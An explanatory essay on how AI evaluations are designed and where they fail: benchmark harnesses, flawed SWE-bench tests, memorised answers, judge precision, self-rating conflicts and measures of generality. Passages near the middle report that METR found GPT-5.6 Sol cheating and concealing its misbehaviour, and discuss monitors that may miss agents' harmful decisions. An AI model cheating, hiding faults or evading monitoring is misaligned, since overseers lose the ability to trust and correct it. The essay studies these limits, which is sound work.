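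OpenAI had already made a case for the second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Judging a model without these memory features is a little like judging Otto without his notebook.

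Each of Astra's scores is true for everyone if it is stated with its harness, just as a train's speed is if it is stated with its frame of reference. But there is no rule for converting one score into the other, and a score reported without its harness can easily mislead. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. When both models use the standard harness, Astra leads by about 55 points instead of 92.

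Comparing a system with people also requires choosing which people to count and which tools to allow. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out the people who didn't complete a level probably makes this standard harder to beat. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. In another harness, Astra could also write and run code, and it wrote programs such as a maze solver. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

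### When the test is wrong

An evaluator who has settled the scoring rule and the boundary can still get the result wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI released it in 2024, after engineers reviewed an earlier version and removed problems they found faulty.

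OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. In one problem, a user wanted a tool that draws diagrams of code to show the types of variables. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a working solution that uses another name will fail.
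- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for repairs to two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of those 138 problems is 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without knowing the hidden tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure whether one model was better than another.

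If success just meant passing the evaluator's test, the engineers would have had no errors to find. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String", and anybody can run the altered tool and see whether it does. The engineers therefore had more to go on than their own opinion, though someone who thinks that observers make systems intelligent may reply that they just replaced one evaluator's verdict with their own.

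The mathematical function is a less clear-cut case. If the hidden tests define the goal, the models did fail, although nobody had told them what that goal was. The tests are wrong only if the goal is the task set in the description. An evaluator therefore has to state the goal before anyone can say whether the tests are faulty.

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies, itself included, to reproduce details of problems or solutions from memory. These passes are real, but as evidence of intelligence they resemble the replies that Block's machine looks up in a list.

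OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that test too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

### Judges who can't keep up

The engineers could find these errors because they understood the problems. As AI systems improve, their judges may understand less of what they are judging.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, gives this limit a precise form. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. If a system sees some frames from films by Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company, and produces pictures that judges can't tell from real frames, it is intelligent with respect to that style. In a simple version, each judge gives every picture a score between 0 and 1, and an evaluator calculates:

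Δ = the largest gap, for any judge, between the average score of the real frames and that of the new pictures

The system passes if Δ is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε. Suppose the judge with the largest gap gives the real frames an average of 0.90 and the new pictures 0.87. Then Δ is 0.03, so the system passes if ε is 0.05 but fails if ε is 0.01.

Judges also make errors. Ng says a judge's margin of error must be smaller than the tolerance, because no instrument can resolve details finer than its precision. If a judge is accurate only to within 0.05, it can't establish that a system meets a tolerance of 0.01, however good the system's pictures are.

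This warning doesn't fit Ng's formula very well. Under the formula, a system's intelligence depends on which judges the evaluator chooses, so a judge who gives every picture the same score makes any system perfect. But the warning depends on the idea that a system's work can be better than its judges can tell. That makes sense only if judges measure something that exists whether or not they detect it, just as a grain of rice has weight even when a kitchen scale can't register it.

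In some fields, weak judges can reliably check strong work. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 97 by 89. A simple program can likewise check each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, even if no living mathematician could have found the proof. Ng describes another exact check, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, in which a system has to continue a sequence that has a single simplest explanation. The system's answer is right or wrong, although which explanation is simplest depends on the reference machine used.

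A mechanical check still needs an evaluator to translate the problem into a form that a machine can check. If a mathematician writes down the wrong theorem, a proof-checking program will still accept a valid proof of it. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were also mechanical, and they contained mistakes of this kind.

Where no such check exists, an evaluator can judge by outcomes instead, as the weaker planners in Kryven's study tended to do. Someone who can't follow a chess program's calculations can still see that it wins. This works less well for advice whose results take twenty years to appear, and worse still for a system that may be hiding something.

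METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. When an evaluator sees few faults, the system may be behaving well, or it may be hiding its faults too well for the evaluator to find them.

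Companies that monitor their own AI systems face the same uncertainty. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. The rate may be low because the agents are harmless, because the monitor misses harmful decisions, or partly for both reasons.

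### A company that rates itself

Anthropic published that figure in September 2026, together with an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. At level 0 AI has no part in the work, and at level 5 it works without any human. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

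The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of the research and didn't work fully autonomously on any part of it. According to Mint, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

Anthropic used a scale from outside the company, but it chose the records and supplied the raters. Its interests could distort the result in either direction, because a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure governments. The ratings may also be wrong without any deception, because a model that fails to detect where its work needed a human to fix it may miss this again when it rates the work.

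These are good practical reasons to want outside evaluators. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered one of the report's sources, a survey about use of the model, weak evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

Outsiders aren't always independent, however. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research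 and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them much the same access as its employees. That access will give the evaluators better evidence, but they also need to be free to publish what they find.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a result is wrong. OpenAI had an interest in blaming faulty tests for its models' failures on SWE-bench Verified. But it also reported that its own models had seen some of the answers, and it published examples that other programmers can check.

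The case for outside evaluators does not support the philosophical claim that intelligence depends on an observer. Shareholders want an outside auditor because managers may exaggerate the profits. They would have no reason to worry about this if the profits were whatever an auditor said. Similarly, given Epoch AI's definition of leading, Claude either led about a quarter of the work or it didn't, and bias matters because it may lead a rater to misreport this. Claude could even rate itself accurately, but other people would have little reason to trust the result without checking it.

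### One intelligence or many?

People may disagree about what a test measures even if the test is flawless and the evaluator is impartial. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two conceptions of intelligence that they think guide researchers, often without the researchers noticing. Realists believe that intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common scale.

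Realists and pluralists may draw opposite conclusions from the same results. If larger language models do better at law, mathematics and conversation, a realist may see progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist may see improvement on separate tests. Realists also tend to prefer tests that combine many tasks into one score, as ARC-AGI does, while pluralists tend to prefer separate tests for separate abilities, such as working out what other people believe. Many researchers hold views in between.

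"Realism" here combines the claims that intelligence is real and that it is a single thing. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people can accept one without the other. For example, someone may think that planning and language are separate abilities, each as independent of observers as mass is. So pluralism, the view that intelligence is several things, is not by itself an argument that intelligence depends on an observer.

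But one pluralist argument is relevant to it. Desert ants find their way back to the nest by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. A realist may say that ants and people both solve the problem of path planning. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is an analyst's description and that the problem "only exists from an external perspective".

"Path planning" is our description, but an ant can get lost even if nobody has ever heard of it. Suppose somebody picks up an ant on its way home and puts it down ten metres further east. If it navigates by distance and direction, it will look for its nest about ten metres too far east, and it may die there. Pluralists have a better case when they deny that this is the *same* problem as a commuter's drive home, because whether the two are the same depends on how much detail we include in the description.

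Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism also has a drawback. If every species that copes with its surroundings is intelligent in its own way, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that it may then be more useful to compare other properties, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to others.

### Measuring breadth instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence, meaning how widely and reliably a system performs. They think this requires neither a hidden property called intelligence nor a fixed list of important tasks. A fixed list can mislead. For example, an engineer might build a robot that excels at handball and badminton, then find that it plays polo very badly.

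One argument against intelligence tests is that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI don't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. But people may prefer an answer because it is friendlier or easier to read, so the mismatch may be due as much to how people vote as to what ARC-AGI measures.

Their own measure starts from a system's average performance over a range of tasks. An average can hide important differences, however. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 4. One system solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it. A second system solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Both solve 50% overall, but users can rely on the first for easy tasks and never quite know what to expect from the second. Dhar and colleagues capture this with a measure of spread, S:

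S² = ∫ (d − m)² × p(d) dd

generality = 1/S

Here d is difficulty, p(d) is the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves, and m is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. For the reliable system, S² is 2/3 and generality is 1.22. For the erratic one, S² is 8/3 and generality is 0.61, so the reliable system counts as twice as general.

The formula gives strange results when systems solve different shares of the tasks. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of 3.46, which is higher than the reliable system's, even though the reliable system can solve all the same tasks and many more. An evaluator who uses this figure also has to report the total each system solves.

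The evaluator still has to choose the range of tasks and a scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues relate difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, but these vary from one solver to another. A calculator can easily multiply two fifty-digit numbers, which is hard for a person, but it cannot recognise a friend in a crowd, which most people do easily. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. That is sensible for judging whether AI could do people's jobs, but it builds a human standard into the measure.

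### Strange intelligence

A human standard causes particular trouble if AI systems have very different strengths from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems do. By "strange" they mean that a system combines abilities and failings in ways unfamiliar to us. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think anyone can reduce a system's profile of abilities to a single number without making arbitrary choices. One model of general intelligence may give a system a score of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, will always give a very different one. Legg and Hutter's measure has this problem with its imaginary environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel find it in ordinary tasks as well.

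A single absurd mistake doesn't show that a system is unintelligent. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways that people can't see, and critics take such mistakes as proof that the classifier doesn't understand what it sees. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that are invisible to us. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

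A single excellent result, such as a language model's high score on an IQ test, doesn't show that the model's abilities are broad. ARC Prize, for instance, considers Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games Astra played have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a strong case against a complete ranking of all systems, but some comparisons don't depend on how an evaluator weights the tasks. If one system is at least as good as another at every task on a list, and better at some, it ranks higher under any weighting. Leike and Hutter proved that no system has this advantage over another across all computable environments, but one version of a program may well be better than its predecessor at every task people care about. The weights matter when each system does something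 better than the other.

### What a report should state

A bare number conceals the evaluator's choices. Readers can judge an evaluator's verdict on an AI system much better if the report states:

- which model the evaluator tested, with what harness, tools, memory and reasoning effort, and at what cost;
- what goal the evaluator gave the system, or expected it to discover, and why these tasks are a fair sample of what the verdict covers;
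- what counted as success and as cheating, and how far the result changes under other reasonable rules;
- how often the check rejects good work or accepts bad work, and whether the system could have seen the answers beforehand;
- under what conditions people or other systems attempted the same tasks;
- the results for each kind of task, including odd failures, and the weights behind any overall score;
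- who did the rating, what interest they had in the result, and who could change or block the report.

Some evaluators already do part of this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses, and METR published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of only the one its usual rule produces.

Someone writing a short report on Astra might say that ARC Prize tested it on games it had to work out for itself. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and high reasoning effort, at a cost of about $19,000, and 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort, at about $26,000. The writer would add that the games don't test open-ended work. A realist and a pluralist could both accept the whole report and still disagree about how intelligent Astra is.
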